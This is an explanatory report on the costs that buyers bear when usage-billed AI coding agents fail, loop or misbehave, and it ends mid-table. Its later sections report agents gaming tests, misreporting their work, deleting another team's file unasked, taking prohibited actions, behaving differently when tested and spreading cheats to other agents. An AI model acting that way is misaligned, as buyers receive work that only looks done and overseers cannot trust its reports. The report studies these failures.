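# Who pays when AI agents billed by usage misbehave

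## How AI agents are billed and what counts as misbehavior

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it plans, uses tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the results and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what the model receives at each step. Many companies sell agents under usage-based pricing, charging for the resources a run consumes, whatever the result. The buyer therefore pays for a failed run and again for the next run, which tries to repair it. The buyer's share of that cost depends on the form of pricing and the number of sellers between the buyer and the model.

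### Tokens and the growth of an agent's bill

Sellers usually charge by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. They quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (everything the harness sends to the model) and output (everything the model writes). The code-hosting company GitHub publishes these rates for its coding assistant, Copilot. In November 2026, GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output. Two further rates apply to caching, in which the provider stores processed text so that the model doesn't have to process it again at the next call. Storing text costs $5 per million tokens, and rereading it costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary input rate.

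Most of an agent's input is text the model has already processed. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness resends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies and the results from every tool. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the harness sends 2,000 tokens in the first call, 4,000 in the second and 20,000 in the tenth, for a total of 110,000. A run of n steps that adds c tokens per step sends c × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input.

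The table below shows what such runs cost at Claude Opus 5.5 rates if the model writes 500 tokens per step and, with caching, the buyer pays the storage rate once for each new token and the rereading rate after that.

| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.54 | $0.22 |
| 20 | 420,000 | $1.88 | $0.48 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $41.40 | $3.98 |

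With caching, the cost of a short run grows nearly in proportion to its length. Caching works only while the start of the conversation stays identical from call to call and the stored copy has not expired, so a small change in the harness can more than double the price of the same work.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary chats. In June 2026 the technology news site TechSpot reported developer Neil Hewitt's point that anyone who keeps one chat going for three days sends the entire conversation as input with every new request. Some models also have higher rates for long calls. On GitHub's list, the input rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 rises from $0.10 to $0.50 when a call exceeds 100,000 input tokens. The run above would reach that point at its fifty-first step.

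The choice of model affects the cost more than any of this. *Copilot AI Credits*, a guide for state agencies from the Indiana Office of Technology, prices the same agent session (50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens) at about $0.01 on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and $1.00 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A failed session of that size costs about a hundred times as much on Claude Fable 5.

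### Pricing forms and the risk of a bad run

Who pays for a bad run depends partly on whether anyone notices it. A failure is visible if the buyer can see that the agent did not do the task, and hidden if the agent appears to have done the task but did not.

| Pricing form | What the buyer pays for | Who bears the cost of a bad run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per token | Every token the model reads or writes | The buyer |
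| Credits | The same use, converted into the seller's own unit | The buyer |
| Effort-based | The seller's measure of the work a request took | The buyer, unless the seller leaves failed work out of the measure |
| Subscription with an allowance | A fixed fee for use up to a limit | Shared within the allowance; the buyer beyond it, if the seller charges for extra use |
| Outcome-based | A defined result, such as a resolved customer request | The seller for visible failures; the buyer for hidden ones that count as results |

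Billing in credits can make prices harder to understand, but it does not change who bears the risk when an agent fails. One Copilot credit equals $0.01, so a user who spends 100 credits on a failed run loses $1 worth of usage.

Effort-based pricing is less clear-cut. Replit, whose agent builds software from written descriptions, charges once per request, at what it calls a checkpoint, and sets the amount by the total effort involved. It defines a checkpoint as the moment when the agent has completed the work and implemented what the user asked for. The definition does not include a test by the buyer, and Replit can also charge for the agent's planning when no code changes, so the pricing only resembles payment for results.

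In a subscription, the allowance (the use included in the fee) hides part of the loss. A failed run within the allowance adds nothing to the month's bill, but it uses up credits. Copilot credits expire at the end of each month, so a user who would have let them lapse loses nothing, while one who later runs out has to replace them at the full rate. The heaviest users are therefore the most exposed to failed runs, even though they pay the same subscription fee as everyone else on the plan.

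Under outcome-based pricing, the seller has to cover the cost of failed attempts from what it charges for successful ones. The buyer may still pay for failures through a higher price, but no longer carries the risk that a particular task goes badly.

### The chain from model developer to buyer

The company that bills the buyer for an AI agent often relies on another company's model. A model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and sells access to it. An application vendor builds a product on the model and sells that product to the buyer. One company can do both.

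An application vendor that buys model access by the token owes the model developer for every token its agent uses. If the agent loops for an hour, the vendor owes for that hour whether or not it can charge its own customer. A vendor that charges a flat fee or by outcome bears this risk itself, while one that charges by use passes it on to its customers. Replit charges by use when its agent calls outside models on a customer's behalf, deducting the provider's public rate from the customer's credits.

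The model developer bears the risk only if it refunds bad runs, or if it sells agents itself at a flat fee or by outcome. When it sells agents this way, its loss is the cost of the computing, which may be well below the price it charges others for tokens.

A vendor that passes every token charge on to its customers still has control over how many tokens are used, because it writes the harness, which determines how much text each call sends and how many steps a run may take.

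### GitHub Copilot's move to usage-based billing

On 1 June 2026, GitHub shifted the risk of a long, failed Copilot run from itself to its customers. Until then, subscribers had a monthly allowance of requests. When it announced the change in April, GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed "much of the escalating inference cost" (inference is the running of a trained model). If an agent spent an hour repeating itself without making progress, GitHub bore most of the cost. The user also bore part of the cost of failure, since asking for a correction used up another request.

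GitHub replaced those requests with credits. It now counts input, output and cached tokens and converts them into credits at each model's listed rate. GitHub (2026) confirmed on 1 June that the system was live for all users. Simple code completions stayed free, and people on annual plans could keep the old system until their plans expired. GitHub also stopped letting users who had run out of requests carry on with a cheaper model. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, users who run out of credits can now move to a larger plan, set a budget for extra credits or wait until the next month.

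GitHub still absorbs some costs. It kept subscription prices the same and at first announced credits equal in value to the price, so the $10 plan would include $10 of credits. It then added a second portion. The $10 plan now includes 1,500 credits, worth $15; the $39 plan includes 7,000; and a new $100 plan includes 20,000. GitHub describes the added portion as variable, so it can shrink or grow.

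In companies, employees' credits go into a common pool, so one person's runaway session can use up credits that colleagues would have spent. Administrators can set a budget for each user, or stop all use when the pool is empty. Indiana's technology office limits each state agency to the credits its own seats contribute. These caps limit the loss from a bad run, but they don't refund the credits already used.

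Most of the public evidence on how bills changed comes from individual users. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) described people who had reportedly used a month's allowance in less than a day, and others whose earlier monthly use would have cost thousands of dollars, according to GitHub's own estimating tool. TechSpot reported that one user spent about 94 credits on a simple Minesweeper game and another spent 5,000, a quarter of the largest plan's monthly allowance, on a couple of sets of code changes. The developer Henri Kinnunen used 161 credits in a productive day by making small, deliberate changes. People with alarming bills are more likely to post them, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical user. They also don't separate failed runs from useful work, but they do show that costs had varied widely under a system that counted only requests.

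A seller can also raise the buyer's costs through a default setting. In August GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's code review, which checks proposed changes to a program, would move from its "Lite" effort level to "Balanced" on 28 September unless the customer had explicitly chosen Lite. GitHub estimates that the average review costs $0.25 at Lite and $1.50 at Balanced, plus a separate charge for computing time. GitHub selects the review model and does not disclose which one it is, so a customer cannot work out the price from the token rates. The deeper review may well be worth the money, but GitHub chose the new default and the customer pays for it, even when Copilot's own agent wrote the code under review.

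### Five kinds of bad run

None of these charges depends on why a run went badly, but the remedies do. Suppose an online shop has a function that rounds sales tax incorrectly. An automated test compares the function's result with the correct total for one sample order, so the test fails. The shop asks an agent to correct the function.

In an ordinary failure, the agent works on the task and gets it wrong. If a test still fails at the end, the failure is visible. If the agent fixes rounding for sales but breaks it for refunds, which no test covers, the failure stays hidden until a customer complains.

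In wasteful looping, an agent keeps making much the same edit and rerunning the same test after earlier attempts have shown that the edit does not work. The problem is more the cost of the run than its result. If a job that needs ten steps takes forty, it costs $1.11 instead of $0.22 at the cached rates above, though the fortieth step may still produce a correct function. A hard problem can also take forty steps, but then the attempts differ and each rules something out. Looping is also different from a correction loop, in which a user sends repeated paid requests to get the agent to fix its earlier work.

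Reward hacking means satisfying the test or measure of success without doing what was intended. Here the agent might change the expected total in the test to match the wrong figure, or leave the rounding unchanged and add a special case that returns the right total only for the sample order. Either way, the test passes and the shop keeps charging the wrong tax. In the refund error above, by contrast, the test was still a fair check of what it covered. Reward hacking does not require the model to have intended anything, and anyone who reads the changed code can see what happened. The buyer pays for the false repair, and later for finding it and making the real one.

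An agent can complete its task well and still take a harmful action outside it. For example, it might correct a function as asked, then delete real orders from a shop's live database because they look like test data. The token bill doesn't reflect the size of this loss, since a command that deletes a database may be only a dozen tokens long.

The fifth kind is a fault in the seller's software or billing, which can occur even when the model's work is flawless. After a dropped connection, the harness might send the same call twice and the seller might charge for both. If the harness inserted the current time at the top of the conversation at every step, the cache would never match. The buyer would pay the storage rate for the whole conversation at every step, and the ten-step run would cost $0.65 instead of $0.22. The code the shop receives would look the same, so the fault can be found only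 in the usage records, which the seller keeps.

One run can involve several of these kinds of misbehavior, as when an agent loops for a long time and then alters a test. Different companies also control the causes. A model developer can train a model to tamper with tests less often, while the application vendor is better placed to limit the number of steps or keep the agent away from a live database.

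Sometimes the buyer's own instruction causes the failure. If the shop had written only "make the tests pass", an agent that edited the expected total would have done what it was told. It is still reasonable to call this reward hacking, because almost any programmer would understand that the test is meant to check the tax calculation. An instruction like "tidy up the tax code" is harder to judge. If the agent removes a function that nothing in the project uses, and this breaks a partner company's program that relied on it, a careful human might have made the same deletion.

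A workable test of fault is what the agent could have found out. If the project's documentation mentioned the partner, or if the risk was plain enough that the agent should have asked before the deletion, the agent is at least partly at fault. If nothing pointed to the partner, the fault lies with the instruction. Under usage-based pricing, the buyer pays for the run in either case. If a contract withholds payment for failed work, both parties have money at stake in deciding where the fault lies, and the seller has good reason to insist on a precise definition of the task before the run begins.

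## What failed runs, retries and corrections cost the buyer

The buyer pays for failed runs as well as successful ones, so the price of a single run is a poor guide to what an agent costs. A better guide is the cost per completed task, which is the total spending on a kind of task, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks properly finished.

### The cost per completed task

Suppose the buyer can see every failure and reruns the agent until it succeeds. Suppose also that retries are independent, so each attempt has the same probability of success, p, whatever happened before. The buyer then needs 1/p attempts on average. One of them succeeds, which leaves an average of 1/p − 1 failures, or (1 − p)/p. If a successful run costs c_s and a failed run costs c_f, then:

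Cost per completed task = c_s + ((1 − p)/p) × c_f

Suppose a successful run costs the buyer $1 and a failed run costs $2. An agent that succeeds half the time fails once, on average, for every task it completes, so each completed task costs $3.00. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails once for every four completed tasks, so each costs $1.50.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) has an earlier version of this formula, the expected cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The two are equal because an attempt costs p × c_s + (1 − p) × c_f on average, and dividing that by p gives the expression above. If the agent can never do the task, the expected cost of a success is infinite.

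The formula leaves out the user's time. Someone has to check each result and, after a failure, set up the next attempt. If that takes five minutes per run and the person's time costs $60 an hour, each run costs another $5. A completed task then costs $13.00 instead of $3.00 at a 50% success rate, and $7.75 instead of $1.50 at 80%. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. They describe the engineers' time as the larger cost, although their data did not include it.

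### When retries fail for the same reason

Retries are rarely independent, because some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. Suppose that, of 200 tasks at the same prices, the agent cannot do 75 and has an 80% chance of completing each of the other 125. Its success rate on first attempts is still 50%, but retrying the 100 failures once would produce about 20 successes, compared with 50 if retries were independent.

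| Attempt | Tasks tried | Tasks completed | Spending | Spending per task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 200 | 100 | $300 | $3 |
| Second | 100 | 20 | $180 | $9 |
| Third | 80 | 4 | $156 | $39 |

If retries were independent, every row would show $3. Here, a failure suggests that the agent may be unable to do the task, so impossible tasks make up a larger share of those left after each round. After the third attempt, 76 tasks remain, and the agent can do only one of them.

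In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often retries succeed, testing five small models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. First attempts succeeded 27.9% to 41.7% of the time, but second attempts at the failed tasks succeeded only 10.6% to 19.0% of the time. The best model solved 70.7% of the tasks within eleven attempts. If its retries had succeeded at the same rate as its first attempts, it would have solved more than 99%. Larger models would have different rates, but the drop should appear wherever tasks differ in difficulty.

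In the same experiment, Liufu and colleagues restored the original code before each retry and showed the model its failed change and the test results. Two of the three models they compared did worse this way than when they made two fresh attempts. The third, which the researchers had trained to recover from failures, did better. With a weak model, at least, starting again may be a better use of money than explaining what went wrong.

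A correction loop can also build on faulty work. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 26 programming projects whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. The agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds when they started from a correct version of the earlier work. That figure overstates the damage from the agents' own mistakes, because the benchmark stops a trial at its first failure and counts every later round as failed. This is why it has 2,931 failures at round seven and only 886 at round one, and it means the agents never attempted many of the "failed" rounds. The benchmark also doesn't let an agent repair a failed round, so it cannot show what a correction loop costs.

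### What failed runs cost in practice

The clearest dollar figures come from Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They ran four coding agents on 404 bugs that each required changes in at least two places. Each agent tried each bug once, and a repair counted as successful if the program then passed all available tests. The costs are estimates at November 2025 prices.

| Agent | Success rate | Successful run | Failed run | Cost per repair | Share of spending on failed runs |
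| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 87% | $0.17 | $0.30 | $0.22 | 20% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 93% | $1.88 | $3.69 | $2.17 | 13% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 27% | $0.49 | $0.62 | $2.17 | 77% |
| Gemini-cli (Google) | 43% | $0.37 | $2.02 | $3.05 | 88% |

A failed repair attempt cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as a successful one. The formula above reproduces the cost per repair to within a cent. A successful run of Qwen Code cost about a quarter as much as one of Claude Code, but Qwen Code failed so often that its cost per successful repair, including failed runs, was the same. The figures for Codex are the least certain because it did not log its token use, so Nashid and colleagues estimated it from the text of prompts and replies.

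Expensive failures matter most for agents that fail often. If Gemini-cli's failed runs had cost no more than its successful ones, its cost per repair would have fallen from $3.05 to $0.86, while Claude Code's would have fallen only from $2.17 to $2.03 under the same assumption. Users also waited longer for failed runs, which took about 12 minutes on average across the agents, compared with less than 5 for successful ones.

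In other measurements, failed runs also tended to use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested one task with seven harnesses and five models. The agent had to find an issue in a GitHub project, apply a supplied change, submit it for review and count some files. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run (elsewhere the paper gives 170,937 and 83,600). In Shen and colleagues' benchmark, failing runs produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing runs at the same round.

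*SWE-Effi* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern earlier. It found that unresolved attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones, according to Trivedi and Schmitt's *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, most of them from 2025, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognize an impossible task, so they keep searching, retrying and rereading.

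### How much of the extra cost is waste

A hard task can cause both a long run and a failure, so a failed run may be expensive without being wasteful. Nashid and colleagues' comparison cannot separate waste from difficulty, because the failed and successful runs were on different bugs. The 12 bugs that no agent repaired needed an average of 5.7 separate changes, against 3.8 for the whole set.

Alier Forment and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same task throughout, but the harness and the model still varied. The two cheapest harnesses, pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs, which lowered the median for completed runs but not for failed ones. Only 6 of the 46 runs failed. In one of them, the agent gave up after finding the issue, so it used about half the tokens that the same model and harness needed to complete the task through a different tool interface.

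Shen and colleagues compared passing and failing runs at the same round, but not necessarily on the same project, and they say the direction of cause is unclear. The gap between passing and failing runs was smallest, at 1.1 times, in the first round, which had by far the most runs.

In Bai and colleagues' data, GPT-5 used fewer than 500,000 extra tokens on the tasks that every model failed, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. Both models attempted the same tasks, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. Kimi-K2 also used more tokens on easy tasks, but the extra tokens it used on the failed tasks produced no solutions.

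Comparing repeated runs of one agent on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. In the more expensive runs, agents also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, which is consistent with wasteful looping.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *SWE-Marathon*, ranking the runs within each of 20 very long programming tasks by tokens used. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. With about 260 runs in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the runs came from different models and harnesses.

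Spending more on the same task therefore seems to buy little extra success, but the difference between failed and successful runs in these comparisons is far less than fivefold. Much of the gap in the headline ratios probably comes from harder tasks. Some of the rest is also unavoidable, because an agent may have to try a wrong approach to find out that it is wrong. The buyer owes the same amount whatever the cause, but the cause affects how much a better agent could save.

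### How much the harness adds

The choice of harness can affect the buyer's bill more than whether a run succeeds. In Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens with pi and 288,808 with qwen-code, about 20 times as many. One small model finished the task with 17,416 tokens in Tau but needed 2.4 million in Codex when it was connected to GitHub's full set of tools. By comparison, when the researchers repeated runs without changing anything, the highest token count was typically 1.5 times the lowest.

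A short task exaggerates these differences. Claude Code sent about 22,000 tokens, including descriptions of 27 built-in tools, before it received any information about the task. Pi used fewer tokens for the whole job. On longer work, these initial tokens make up a smaller share of the total. Even so, Desai and colleagues found that the same model could use up to 12 times as many tokens in one harness as in another. Agarwal and colleagues cite a smaller difference, about 2.5-fold, in the cost of adding a finished feature to a program.

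A harness can also prolong a failed run by not stopping a loop. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested four harnesses with small models and measured their use of energy and other resources. The failed runs that used the most energy often came from harnesses that let the model repeat itself, while some of the low-energy runs had stopped too soon.

Buyers can partly control the cost by how they describe a task. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five programming tasks with descriptions of varying detail. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. Cleaner code has a smaller effect. Trivedi and Schmitt found that Claude Code used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on cleaner versions of the same programs, with no change in its success rate. The largest savings are in the harness, but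 it belongs to the application vendor, which may earn revenue from the harness's extra tokens under usage-based pricing.

### Why it is hard to quote a price in advance

A buyer would be better protected if the seller quoted a price before the run, but the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens.

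Judging a task's difficulty beforehand helps only a little in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Human experts estimated how long each task in the benchmark would take a programmer. Of the tasks they estimated would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they estimated would take over an hour.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to inspect each project and predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), and every model tended to guess too low. A seller that relied on these predictions would lose money on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best correlation, spent about a third of the cost of the task on making a prediction, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task.

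A trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal used four tasks to learn how the description and the amount of reasoning affect cost, then predicted the cost of a fifth. Without a trial on the fifth task, the median error was 161%. One trial, costing $0.11, cut this to 36%. After one trial, a seller would still have to quote 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases. Ten trials only reduced this to 1.7 times.

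A seller who used this method to quote a price would face two problems. The trial is a full attempt at the task, so the seller may have finished the job before naming a price. Failures were also rare on four of the five tasks, which Smékal's agents solved at least 98% of the time. A price for completed work would have to cover failed attempts, so the seller would need to predict the success rate as well as the cost of a run.

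A seller with many customers could charge everyone the average cost of a run and use the surplus from cheap runs to cover expensive ones. But customers often know which of their tasks are difficult, and those with the hardest tasks would gain most from a flat price. Bai and colleagues expect usage-based pricing to remain the most practical option until predictions improve.

### What budgets and caps protect

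A buyer who can't get a reliable quote can still limit spending. Desai and colleagues' runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the longest reached 877 million. Even at $0.20 per million tokens, GitHub's rate for rereading stored text with Claude Opus 5.5, the average run would cost about $5 and the longest about $175. A cap on each run stops the agent at a chosen amount, while a monthly budget like GitHub's limits the total across all runs.

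A spending cap limits the loss, but the buyer still bears it and may end up paying for a half-edited program. Resuming the work can also cost more. In the 100-step run priced earlier, the conversation had grown to 200,000 tokens. If the buyer raises the budget the next day, after the stored copy has expired, storing that conversation again costs $1.00, whereas rereading it without the interruption would have cost $0.04.

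Caps can also stop runs that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to predict failure and stop early, warns that such a policy can lower the success rate without anyone noticing, so the paper reports the successful runs lost alongside the resources saved.

The formula shows when a cap is worthwhile. The agent in the earlier example succeeds half the time, at an average of $1 per success and $2 per failure. If a cap stops every run that reaches $1, each failure costs $1, but the cap also stops the fifth of successful runs that would have cost $1.80 on average. The success rate drops to 40%, and the remaining successes average $0.80. With 1.5 failures per success, the cost per completed task is $0.80 + 1.5 × $1, or $2.30, down from $3.00.

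If each run also takes $5 of someone's time, the tighter cap raises the full cost of a completed task from $13.00 to $14.80, even though the token bill falls, because the lower success rate means more results to check. A tight cap makes the most sense for work that runs unattended and has an automatic test of the result. When a person has to review every attempt, a looser cap may be cheaper.

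## Reward hacking and work that only looks finished

An automatic test lets a buyer leave an agent unattended, because nobody has to check each attempt by hand. This is safe only if the test fails whenever the agent hasn't done the work. An agent that reward hacks passes the test without doing the work, so the failure stays hidden from the buyer.

### How training can reward a hack

Model developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program in the training environment scores each result. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same task.

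Suppose the model tries to fix a bug 100 times and scores 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It fixes the bug in 40 attempts and passes by altering a test in 2 others. The average score is 0.42, so all 42 passing attempts are 0.58 above average, and training reinforces each hack as strongly as each real fix. If the task is impossible because a test expects a wrong answer, every honest attempt scores 0. Only the two hacks then score above average, so training reinforces only them.

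Such flaws have occurred in real training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that were vulnerable to simple hacks. In one hack, the agent's code ends the test program early and signals success. In another, it redefines equality so that every comparison between an actual and an expected result returns true.

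Developers look for these flaws. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The problems also included broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share open to reward hacking was smaller. Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them, but it also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

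Rewarding honesty doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can hack that reward too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. Among other things, the model had learned to raise its honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers.

### What the buyer receives

In the online shop's case, an agent that alters the test also reports that it has fixed the tax calculation, so the shop starts using the code. If the test had still failed, the shop could have tried again or given the job to a programmer before any customer paid the wrong tax.

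An agent's own report is weak evidence that it did the work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may report much more honestly, but asking an agent whether it cheated is still a poor check. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

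A buyer can't identify a hack from the token bill, because a hack can cost less or more than a real repair. At the cached rates used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, an agent that fixes the code in ten steps costs $0.22. An agent that edits the test instead and stops after four steps costs $0.08, while one that tries to fix the code for 29 steps and edits the test on the thirtieth costs $0.77.

Hidden failures also make the cost per completed task look lower than it is. Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks, hacks 5 and visibly fails 15. Finished and hacked runs cost $1 each and visible failures cost $2 each, so the total is $115. The buyer records 85 completed tasks at $1.35 each, but the agent completed only 80, at $1.44 each. The difference is small because it includes only tokens, not later repairs and damage.

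### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines rates from both sources.

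| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

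Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is closer to a harmful action outside the task than to a false repair, so the cheating rates don't show how often a buyer would receive work that hadn't been done.

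AISI also used a broad definition, counting any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. It did not prompt the models to cheat. Some models broke rules they had recognized. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

### Why test rates differ from rates in ordinary work

Testers choose scenarios that give an agent a chance to cheat, and many ordinary tasks may offer none. If one task in twenty offered such a chance, and an agent took it 4.1% of the time, it would cheat on about 0.2% of all tasks. The rate in ordinary work could also be higher than in the testers' scenarios, since ordinary projects can have weak tests and vague instructions. A buyer who doesn't know how often agents get the chance to cheat can't use the testers' rate to work out the rate in ordinary work.

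Instructions can also affect how often a model hacks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, covers coding problems that no honest solution could pass. Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them with no instruction about hacking and 20.0% when told not to. These rates are for impossible tasks, which are probably rare in most companies' work.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behavior and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this changed the model's behavior. The figure is therefore a reason to distrust rates measured in tests, but it gives no way to tell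 whether they are too high or too low.

Testers can miss hacks too. AISI used another language model to search the records of each run and treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about a model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces this problem by planting hacks that a program can reliably detect, but this makes the opportunity to cheat even more artificial.

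Evidence from ordinary use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model labeled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and some incidents received several labels. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many runs users made in total. The collection also omits hacks that users never noticed. If the users' accounts are accurate, it does show that people encounter the problem outside tests.

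### How cheating spreads between agents

When several agents share their work, one hack can lead to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing special cases for them. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

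Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see one another's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Seeing a cheat succeed had a larger effect. 94% of team members who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

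Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents both a working method and permission to use it. A rejected cheat left in a shared project may therefore lead to more cheats, each of which someone has to find and repair.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When the record contained one cheater and no label showing whether the system had accepted its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. But when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

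Starting a new conversation may also help. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A buyer who finds a hack has good reason to check the rest of that conversation first.

These rates come from conditions even less like ordinary work than Gray Swan's. Every problem had a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Still, the large differences between otherwise identical groups are good evidence that how often an agent cheats depends partly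 on the work around it.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose reviewing a task costs $20 and catches any hack, while an unnoticed hack costs $600 more than one found in review. A buyer who skips review then loses an average of $600 per task times the share of tasks that are hacked. Review saves money when that share is above 20/600, or about 3.3%.

At Claude Fable 5.2's test rate of 4.1%, skipping review would cost $24.60 per task, so review saves money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, skipping review would cost only $4.80, so catching hacks does not cover the cost of review, though review may find other errors. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval puts the cost of skipping review between $7.20 and $46.80, so it is unclear whether review would save money, even if the test rate applied to ordinary work.

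The token bill can be much smaller than any of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A task that uses 250,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens therefore costs $4 without caching. For 100 such tasks at a 4.1% hack rate, the average costs are:

| Item | Cost for 100 tasks |
| --- | --- |
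| Tokens | $400 |
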